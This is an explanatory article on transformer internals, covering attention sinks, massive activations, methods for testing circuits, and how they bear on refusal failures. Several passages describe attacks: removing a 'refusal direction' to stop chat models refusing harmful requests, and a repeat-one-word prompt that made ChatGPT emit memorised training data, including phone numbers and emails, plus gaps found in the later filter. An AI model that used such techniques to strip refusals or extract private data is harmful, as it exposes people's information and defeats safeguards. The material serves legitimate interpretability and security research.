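# Attention sinks, induction heads and repeated input in transformers, and what they explain about lost refusals

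## How attention works, and how researchers test what a component does

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. They process text partly through many small units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In many models, much of the attention goes to the first token of the input, whatever that token means (an attention sink), and some heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the text (induction heads). Researchers have used both findings to explain failures that seem unrelated: a model told to repeat one word drifts into unrelated text, another writes the same passage over and over, and a chat model answers requests it was trained to refuse. Each explanation is a causal claim about a network with billions of parameters, so its reliability depends on the experiment used to test it.

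### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of typically several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the arithmetic for Llama, Meta's family of open models, whose design has strongly influenced other open families such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, and "neuron" usually means one of its internal units. Both blocks follow the same rule:

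new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion parameters, applies this rule 64 times, twice in each of its 32 layers. The last step turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. The model chooses a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Blocks only add to the stream, so an extreme value that an early block writes stays there until a later block adds its opposite. Before each block, normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length, so the block receives only the vector's direction. For example, (3, 4) and (300, 400) become the same input. If one coordinate is far larger than the others, rescaling therefore shrinks the others almost to zero.

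Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws a token at random from those probabilities. Temperatures below 1 favour the most probable tokens, while temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance.

### The attention formula

For each token, an attention head computes three shorter vectors from the normalised residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The score between the current token i and an earlier token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. An operation called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q,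 K and V:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

M is the causal mask. It adds 0 to the score of every token up to and including the current one, and minus infinity to the score of every later token. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. As a result, no token receives information from the text that follows it. The first token is unusual under this mask because it can attend only to itself and every other token can attend to it.

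If an attention head can attend to three tokens and their scores are 4, 1 and 1, softmax first takes the exponentials, which are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7. It then divides each by their total of about 60, giving weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Scores of 14, 11 and 11 would give the same weights, since only the differences between scores matter, and scores of 1, 1 and 1 would give each token a third. Because softmax weights always sum to one, the head must distribute its full weight among the tokens it can attend to, even when no earlier token is useful.

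The same constraint means that a passage can lose attention without anything happening to the passage itself. Keep the score of 4 and raise the number of competing tokens with score 1 from two to a hundred, and the weight falls from 0.91 to 0.17. With a thousand competitors it is 0.02. This is dilution, and it comes out of the formula before anyone has looked inside a trained model. (Trained heads can of course learn larger gaps between scores, so how much dilution happens in practice is a matter for measurement.)

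A large attention weight can also have little effect. The head adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so if a token's value vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.91 on it contributes almost nothing.

### How models learn to refuse, and the refusal direction

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with the desired replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces replies, people or a model of their preferences rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent additions, such as training a model to reason before it answers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) points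 out that the standard objectives shape the model's behaviour without constraining how the network implements it.

The best-known finding about that implementation dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream just after each instruction ended, and took the difference between the two averages:

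refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This gave one candidate vector for every layer and token position they examined. They kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. When they added it to the residual stream, models refused harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. When they removed the component along that direction from every token at every layer, models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

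The title slightly overstates what the experiment showed. A search that keeps the most effective candidate can show that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, but not that it is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched by gradient descent instead of averaging and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as whole cones of directions that all control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered safety refusals as well as replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet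 pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction, however, left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the prompts unrelated to safety.

For harmful requests, several directions mostly don't compensate for each other when one is removed. Removing a single direction still disabled refusal in all four models that Coalson and Hong tested. To fix this, they retrain the model to refuse while the directions found so far are switched off, which forces new ones to form. Across six kinds of attack, the average success rate against models trained this way was 1.6%.

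The original result still holds in a weaker form, and researchers routinely use the direction as a measuring tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts it by the same subtraction, though between refused and answered prompts, and checks it by adding and removing it. A low reading along the direction is a good sign that refusal is failing, but it doesn't show what lowered the reading. Any explanation that blames attention sinks, induction heads or dilution has to show how they lower it.

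### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The easiest evidence to gather is correlational. A researcher looks at attention weights or neuron activity and finds that some component is active whenever the behaviour occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier work in which attention weights tracked causal importance only weakly, as the near-zero value vector described above would suggest. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) treats the heads found by its correlational search only as candidates until an intervention has tested them. An attention map that shows heavy attention to the first token is also correlational evidence.

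Probing is a more systematic way to look for correlations. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this is because the probe is trained separately from the model and scored without reference to the model's own predictions. The paper describes an experiment in which probes could recover a property even from models that did not need it for their training task. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent either, since the probe may be too weak to find it. One standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it has been memorising labels.

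An alarm, though, may only need the information to be present. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its input. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but this didn't show how the trigger worked. People often cite evidence that a monitor works well as if it showed that an explanation is correct.

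Ablation intervenes on a model by switching a component off and checking how the model's behaviour changes. If a behaviour disappears, it depended on that component in some way. Researchers can switch a component off by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning inside a network and consider the average slightly more principled. Either replacement can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the unusual state may itself cause the damage. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because some heads have backups that become active only when the main head is disrupted. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30%. Comparing the result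 with the ablation of random components of the same size guards against errors caused by the unusual state, but not against those caused by backups.

Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another while leaving the component running. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, where they set chosen entries in the causal mask to minus infinity at certain layers. Their models completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words cut that probability by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. These results are evidence about where information travels, not where the model stores it. Knockout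 blocks only the direct route between two tokens, so information can still pass through a token in between.

Blocking attention to one token also changes the weights on the others, because the remaining weights must still sum to one. In the worked example, blocking the first token changes the weights from 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so each remaining token gets about eleven times as much weight as before. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing token or the extra weight on the others. *Cultural Binding Heads* handles this with a control, blocking a comparable path that should be irrelevant and checking that this has little effect. For an attention sink that holds most of a head's attention, it is hard to find a path of comparable weight to block.

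Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved Louvre value, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English statements about the location of a landmark, so only the components that handle *which* landmark it is can show an effect. Ablation is less precise because it destroys everything a component was doing at once.

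Researchers can copy values in either direction. Copying them from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Copying the other way tests whether the values being replaced are necessary to keep it. If two heads can each produce the behaviour alone, breaking one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both heads, breaking either removes it and restoring only one isn't enough. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism, and in either direction its findings hold only for the kind of prompts it used.

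Patching can also mislead when researchers copy a single direction instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected, but through a pathway the model does not normally use. This happens when the direction combines two unrelated parts, one that tracks the concept but affects nothing downstream, and one that affects the output but does not normally track the concept. The same problem could affect results about refusal directions. Joad and colleagues present their interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant, and do not claim that the model produces refusals through them.

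The ranking is rough, and a careful ablation with controls can be stronger evidence than a sloppy patch. Evidence is persuasive when different methods agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that were not used to find the circuit. Few studies of failures in large models show all four. Even a circuit that passes such tests seldom explains the behaviour fully; Barez and colleagues estimate that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation.

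## Why so much attention goes to the first token

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in their 2023 paper, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and on a long enough text this store outgrows the available memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but Xiao's group found that discarding the first tokens made models break down, even though those tokens usually mattered little to the text. Keeping the first tokens along with the recent ones made generation stable again, even past the length the models had trained on. The group's explanation was that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head's unneeded attention goes to the first tokens.

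*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes massive activations at the tokens that act as attention sinks. A few coordinates of the residual stream reached values several orders of magnitude above the rest, almost only at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops and newlines.

Attention sinks are normal in many heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

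### From the causal mask to the sink

Sun and colleagues (the 2026 team, led by a different Sun) traced how this comes about in Llama and Qwen models. It starts with the causal mask. Since the first token attends only to itself, its weight is always one and the softmax drops out of the formula. What remains is a multiplication by a fixed matrix:

attention output at the first token = W × (normalised vector of the first token)

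W combines the value and output matrices of all the heads in the layer. The model applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt, whereas the attention output for any later token depends on the text before it. In trained models, this map turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction, which the paper calls the spike direction.

The next step happens in a feed-forward block. In Llama, this block takes many pairs of linear readings of its input, passes one reading of each pair through a smooth gating function, and multiplies the two together. For the tokens in question, the gating function leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is a product of two linear readings and therefore quadratic in the input. In a few coordinates k, one term dominates:

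output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalised vector, s is the spike direction, and λₖ is a gain that is far larger in these few coordinates than elsewhere. The output depends on the square of h's alignment with s, so doubling the alignment quadruples the output, and a vector nearly perpendicular to s produces almost none. All the high-gain coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

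This amplification happens in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. In real models, the normalisation step just before the feed-forward block rescales its input and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. They found that the multipliers in this layer give more weight to the coordinates in which the first token is already strong.

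Later blocks typically add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the spike lasts until one or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel it.

While the spike lasts, normalisation shrinks the token's other coordinates almost to nothing. After normalisation, no coordinate can exceed the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 64 for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2 7B. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, just after normalisation in the layer where sinks begin, the first token's largest coordinate in Llama 2 7B was 263 times the average. The attention heads therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the first word is, and each head computes almost the same key from it.

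Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the first token's constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The first token then gets a much higher score on almost any text, and softmax gives it most of the attention weight. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, and attention depends on the content of the text.

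This hardly depends on which token comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position and checked whether it developed a massive activation. Between 98.4% and 99.9% did, and the same tokens rarely did at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. Full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations at later positions. In early layers, many heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so they end up nearly as isolated as the first token and the same mechanism amplifies them.

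### Isolation, position and the start token

If isolation causes a sink, then isolating a token at any position should create one. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by blocking the token in position 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. The same happened in Llama 3 8B.

They then looked for the property that isolation confers. A token that attends to many others receives an average of their value vectors, and in an average the differences partly cancel. An isolated token keeps its own value vector at full strength, so its attention output varies much more from one input to another. When Li and colleagues artificially exaggerated how far a token's attention output departed from the mean, that token also turned into a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not work, which rules out the simplest alternative, that any sufficiently large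 vector attracts attention. (Averaging identical vectors cancels nothing, and Li and colleagues suggest this is why repeated words can produce sinks too.)

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a small model of the averaging. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity α to some common direction, and are otherwise random. If a token spreads its attention with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, then

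expected squared length of its attention output = α² + (1 − α²) × (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the first token the sum of squares is 1, so the result is 1. For a token that attends equally to ten others the sum is 0.1, and with α = 0.5 the result is about 0.33. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls along the text, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. But it is still 0.82 at the second token, which rarely becomes a sink. This and the failed rescaling experiment suggest that length is at most a small part of the signal. The consistent direction that the fixed map produces is a better candidate, and Peng and colleagues find that after two layers the first token's vector points almost the same way for all inputs.

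*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) offers some independent support for the order of events. It reports that two or three layers before a sink appears, there is a brief change in how the token vectors' variation is spread over different directions. Editing that pattern changed the sinks in later layers but not the attention in the edited layer. The pattern predicted sinks better for some sets of prompts than for others, and later layers could undo part of the edit, so it captures only part of what decides where a sink forms.

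Many models put a special start token in front of every input. It always has the same embedding, so a model could learn to recognise the token instead of the position. Peng and colleagues removed it and counted the heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such heads fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%. On average, about 37% of heads in the first layer and nearly all heads in the second had a sink with the start token, and almost none in either layer did without it. From the third layer on, removing the token made no difference. This would be expected if position alone can produce a sink only after the amplifier in the second layer has run, while the start token's own embedding can produce one earlier.

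In Mistral 7B, by contrast, removing the start token cut the share of sink heads from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which often kept later tokens from attending to the first position, so the model never learned to build a sink from position alone. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through training and found that heads in the first two layers never came to use the start token as a sink, unlike those in Llama 3.1 8B. Results about sinks in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

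Barbero and colleagues trained their own small models, with about 120 million parameters. When every training text began with the start token, 91% of heads had a sink on it. Removing the token at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the loss (the prediction error) from 2.69 to 7.56. When training did not reserve the first position for a start token, 65% of heads had a sink on whatever token came first. The loss was 2.70, so a model evidently doesn't need a special token unless it was trained to rely on one.

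### Sinks without massive activations

In the account so far, the massive activation produces the sink. To test whether one can occur without the other, Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better; the share of heads in which some early token received more than 30% of the attention on average; and the largest activation.

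| Training run | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a squashing function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 32 instead of 128 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
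| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Training loss only on positions after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra normalisation limits what each block can add to the residual stream, so huge values cannot build up. It cut the largest activation by 86% but barely changed the share of sink heads. The largest activation was still 520, which leaves some doubt about whether sinks can form without huge values, but the next two rows remove most of it. The squashing function acts on each coordinate separately, so it can't turn a spike into a nearly constant vector as normalisation does, yet it gave the most sinks of the three. Those models still used the first token as a default, so they must have marked it in another way. A model can therefore learn sinks without massive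 activations and without predicting any worse.

Head dimension is the length of a head's queries and keys. A head with only eight numbers per key has little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others, and sinks nearly disappeared in models with such heads. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with 512 heads of dimension 8, which has the same total size as the standard 32 heads of dimension 128, to check whether the smaller attention layer was the cause. Sinks appeared in 11.0% of its heads. This experiment supports the geometric part of the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about whether sinks and massive activations are separable, because both shrank together. The models with small heads also predicted text noticeably worse.

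The table also gives some evidence for the opposite separation, massive activations without sinks. In the rows for weight decay (a training rule that keeps weights small) and for extra training text, sinks and spikes moved in opposite directions, though neither change removed sinks altogether. The last row looks stronger, with a tenfold larger spike and far fewer sinks, but some of the drop in sinks may come from testing the model at positions it had not learned to handle. Sun and colleagues measured sinks over 64 positions in every run, and this model's training never scored its predictions at positions that early. The other two rows don't have this problem.

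All of these results come from networks whose design was changed before training, so they don't show that the sinks in an existing Llama model would survive the loss of its massive activations. That model learned to build its sinks from those activations. An experiment on a trained model suggests that the sinks do depend on them. Shi and colleagues took a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and masked some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most before attention, which partly weakened the sinks. It also slightly improved the model's results, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so at least some of the attention to the first token seems unnecessary.

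### Idle heads

The causal mask explains why the sink is at the *first* token, but not why models learn sinks at all. Vision transformers have no causal mask, and they learn sinks too.

The oldest answer is the one that Xiao's group gave, that sinks take the attention a head has no use for. For the head to be idle, the sink's value vector must be close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turned this into an inequality. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink and its output is no longer than δ, then

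length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector the head can attend to. With 90% of the weight on the sink, V = 1 and an output no longer than 0.05, the sink's value can be at most about 0.17. So a head that is idle because of its sink has to have a small value vector there, and anyone can check whether it does.

Some heads in language models fit this description closely. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. On all other tokens it attends to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector in the text they measured, and the apostrophe has the longest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant in this sense on Wikipedia prose and active on GitHub code. Because such heads are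 idle only on some inputs, pruning one that looks inactive on one kind of text could harm the model's performance on another.

Sun and colleagues provide the best causal evidence for idle heads in language models. When they gave each head a gate that could turn its output down depending on the text, sinks almost vanished. Sinks remained when the gate's setting was fixed. This is hard to explain unless heads had been using sinks to turn down their output when the text called for it.

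### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why idleness is so useful. Every attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average of other tokens' vectors. Over many layers and long texts, repeated averaging makes the tokens more and more alike, until the model can no longer tell them apart. They call this over-mixing, and measure it by asking how much the final vector of token j changes if something slightly changes token i at the input. They prove an upper limit:

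sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × (sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the attention weights along the path)

L is the number of layers, and C limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. A path may pass through other tokens or stay on the same token for a while. A two-step path with a weight of 0.3 at each step contributes 0.09. If a sink takes most of the attention and leaves 0.05 for each step, the contribution falls to 0.0025. Sinks therefore slow the spread of information, and the theory predicts more of them in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts.

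To test this directly, the team changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further without the start token, as the theory predicts. But removing the start token can also harm the model in other ways, and loss jumped when the team did this in their small models, so it is hard to know how much of the extra spread comes from losing the sinks.

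Larger Llama 3.1 models had more sinks, which also agrees with the theory. However, this is a correlation across three models that differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once.

The evidence conflicts on whether longer contexts lead to more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, each on 5 billion tokens in total, and found almost no sinks at the shortest length and many at the longer ones. Sun and colleagues raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 in their much larger models, and the share of heads with sinks rose only from 42.1% to 46.0%. They argue almost the reverse of the over-mixing account, that sinks help with *short*-range prediction because a head that puts its spare attention on the first token can ignore distant text and use nearby tokens.

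These findings could be reconciled if longer contexts make sinks form sooner without making many more of them in the end. The share of sinks in the small models generally grew throughout training, and grew faster with longer contexts, while the larger models had been trained on twenty times as much text. Neither team tested this possibility. The two explanations differ more in when a sink is useful than in what it does. In both, a head uses the first token to avoid mixing in text that would not help, so over-mixing is a theory of *why* heads should be idle and is compatible with the idleness explanation.

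Mistral, which has 32 layers, is some evidence against the stronger claim that models need sinks. When Peng and colleagues removed its start token, nearly all its sinks disappeared, but its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Their texts had at most 64 tokens, so over-mixing might still have appeared on longer ones.

### Tags and broadcasts

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism in which the head using the sink is active rather than idle. The sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and because its value vector is large, every token in the group receives the same large addition, which works as a tag. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, and later layers can use the tag to treat them as a group.

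The paper demonstrates the mechanism in a model with two attention layers. The input is a row of numbers containing a separator, and the model has to average the numbers after the separator. In the first layer, each of those numbers attends to the separator and receives its tag. In the second, the last token attends equally to all the tagged numbers and to nothing else, which gives their average. The theorem shows that a particular choice of weights computes the average this way, so it establishes that the mechanism is sufficient. The paper presents this as a proof that averaging *requires* the mechanism, but other solutions might exist.

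In Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks in the same prompt. The outputs of later tokens clustered according to which sink they attended to, and the clusters were still visible in a much deeper layer. This evidence is correlational. They also compared ways of removing half of the model's weights. Without examples in the prompt, the model did about as well after methods that destroyed some of the sinks as after methods that kept them, but it gained less from examples when some sinks were gone. This is fairly weak evidence that losing tags caused the difference, because removing half the weights changes a great deal besides sinks.

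Zhang and colleagues think the older theories, including idle heads, are probably right about the first token. They think tagging explains sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content.

The size of the value vector separates the two accounts, and Fesser and colleagues used it to run the cleanest test, although only in vision transformers. They sorted sinks into those with values near zero and those with values of normal size, which they call broadcast sinks because many tokens receive the same addition. For near-zero sinks, setting the value to exactly zero changed almost nothing, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to the sink, did real damage. An idle head should behave this way. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero substantially altered the later layers.

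Both kinds of sink exist in the same network, and they look the same in an attention map. A claim that a sink interferes with refusal, for instance, would mean quite different things depending on which kind it was.

Surprisingly, replacing a broadcast sink's value with the value from a different image had only a small effect. The sinks did add something, but it was mostly the same for every image, closer to a constant offset than to information about the image. This weakens the idea that large-valued sinks carry information about the input, at least in these models. It does not refute tagging in language models, where even a constant tag could be informative if only some tokens received it.

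### Gradients

The remaining theory concerns massive activations, and it looks at training instead of at the finished model. During training, a gradient tells the optimiser how the error would respond to a small change in each internal value. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention weights carry gradients backwards as well as values forwards:

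gradient at the sink's value = sum, over all later tokens t, of (attention from t to the sink) × (gradient at the head's output for t)

If thousands of tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Gradients this large could destabilise training if nothing counteracts them.

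Normalisation shrinks the gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the length of the vector being normalised, so a vector a thousand times longer passes back about a thousandth as much. On this view, the model develops a massive activation at the first token because that is the only token that needs its gradient reduced.

To test this, the team changed the backward pass so that gradients shrank wherever a value vector was short, as it usually is at a sink. They tried two versions, one of which left the forward computation unchanged. In models with 300 million parameters, both versions largely kept the sinks and strongly reduced the massive activations. In the version with the unchanged forward computation, the effect must have come through the gradients, which makes this the best-controlled experiment on what massive activations are for. The result agrees with Sun and colleagues'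 finding that sinks can exist without massive activations.

It is also consistent with the mechanism at the start, in which the massive activation comes first and the sink follows, because the two describe different timescales. Each time a trained model reads a text, an early layer produces the massive activation and later layers then form sinks. During training, heads that attend to the first token produce gradients that favor a larger activation, and a larger activation gives those heads a steadier target.

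## Why a model told to repeat one word stops doing so

In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities noticed that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word, wrote it several hundred times and then began writing unrelated text. Other people independently found this repeated-word divergence in early August. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of it came word for word from the model's training data.

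OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team searched nine terabytes of public web text instead. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Some contained people's phone numbers and email addresses. The true number was probably higher. The team checked 494 samples by hand on the web and found memorised text in 150, but the automatic search had caught only 70 of those.

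Ordinary prompts had revealed little of this. When the team prompted the model with random snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the tokens in its replies belonged to memorised passages. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation.

Two details help test explanations. In these experiments, ChatGPT diverged only on words that were a single token; when asked to repeat a longer word, it either kept going or declined. The change was also abrupt. In the sibling model, whose probabilities are available, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

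The team told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to reject inputs that repeated one token many times. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms of service. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, an account of security research at Dropbox, found gaps in the input filter, and OpenAI widened the filter in January 2024. These measures all screen requests and do not change the model.

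Models other than ChatGPT also diverge. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested 12 open models, and all of them diverged, though at very different rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. But the open models almost never diverged into memorised text. The 65-billion-parameter Llama did so in less than 0.14% of cases. Explaining why a model stops repeating therefore may not explain why ChatGPT then produced so much of its training data.

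### How repeats come to look like the first token

Nasr and colleagues made an early guess about the first question in 2023. Developers usually pack several documents into one training text, separated by a special marker, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. The guess was that a long run of one word might have a similar effect. In Llama 7B, the last-layer queries of repeated tokens became more similar to the start token's query as the run grew. This evidence is correlational and doesn't explain why repetition would have that effect.

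Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to the first attention layer of Llama 2 7B. In this layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so its score with itself is close to zero and the heads mostly attend to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so its attention output is just its own value vector.

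After the first attention layer, first tokens and later tokens are linearly separable, and a single neuron was enough to tell them apart perfectly. One layer later, a sink neuron (an early-layer neuron whose output gives a token the very large vector that makes it a sink) activates for first tokens.

In effect, the layer detects whether a token is alone, not whether it comes first. These are equivalent in normal text, where only the first token is alone, but not in a long run of one word. Each repeat can attend to the repeats before it, but they all have the same value vector in this layer because Llama encodes position only in queries and keys. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so the attention output at the five-hundredth repeat is almost what it would be if the word stood alone, and the sink neuron becomes active there too.

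This would also explain why words made of several tokens behaved differently. If two tokens alternate, the average mixes their value vectors, so neither token receives only its own. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Breitenbach and Wood saw divergence on some inputs that don't fit this pattern.

### The convergence theorem

In a real prompt, the repeats come after an instruction and usually a start token, which have value vectors of their own. Yona's group proved that the influence of these earlier tokens disappears as the run of repeats gets longer. Informally, suppose an input has a fixed beginning followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the vector that the transformer computes for the last copy converges to the vector it would compute if that token were the entire input.

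For a single layer the proof is short. Let A be the total attention weight that the last copy puts on the k tokens at the beginning. The remaining weight, 1 − A, goes to copies of the repeated token, which all have the same value vector v. The attention output therefore differs from v only through the share A:

output − v = A × (weighted average of the beginning's value vectors − v)

If no value vector is longer than r, the difference is at most 2rA. The scores in a trained model cannot be arbitrarily far apart, so no single token can hold on to its weight while the number of competitors grows without limit. This puts a ceiling on A:

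distance from the single-token case ≤ 2rA ≤ 2rk e^δ / n

Here δ is a constant that depends on the model's weights and limits how far apart the scores can be. Everything on the right except n is fixed, so the distance shrinks to zero as n grows. The feed-forward block that follows can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so its output converges too.

The proof then extends this to any number of layers by induction. In deeper layers the early repeats no longer match the late ones exactly, because the beginning of the prompt influenced them more. But the number of these early repeats is limited, so the later ones outnumber them too.

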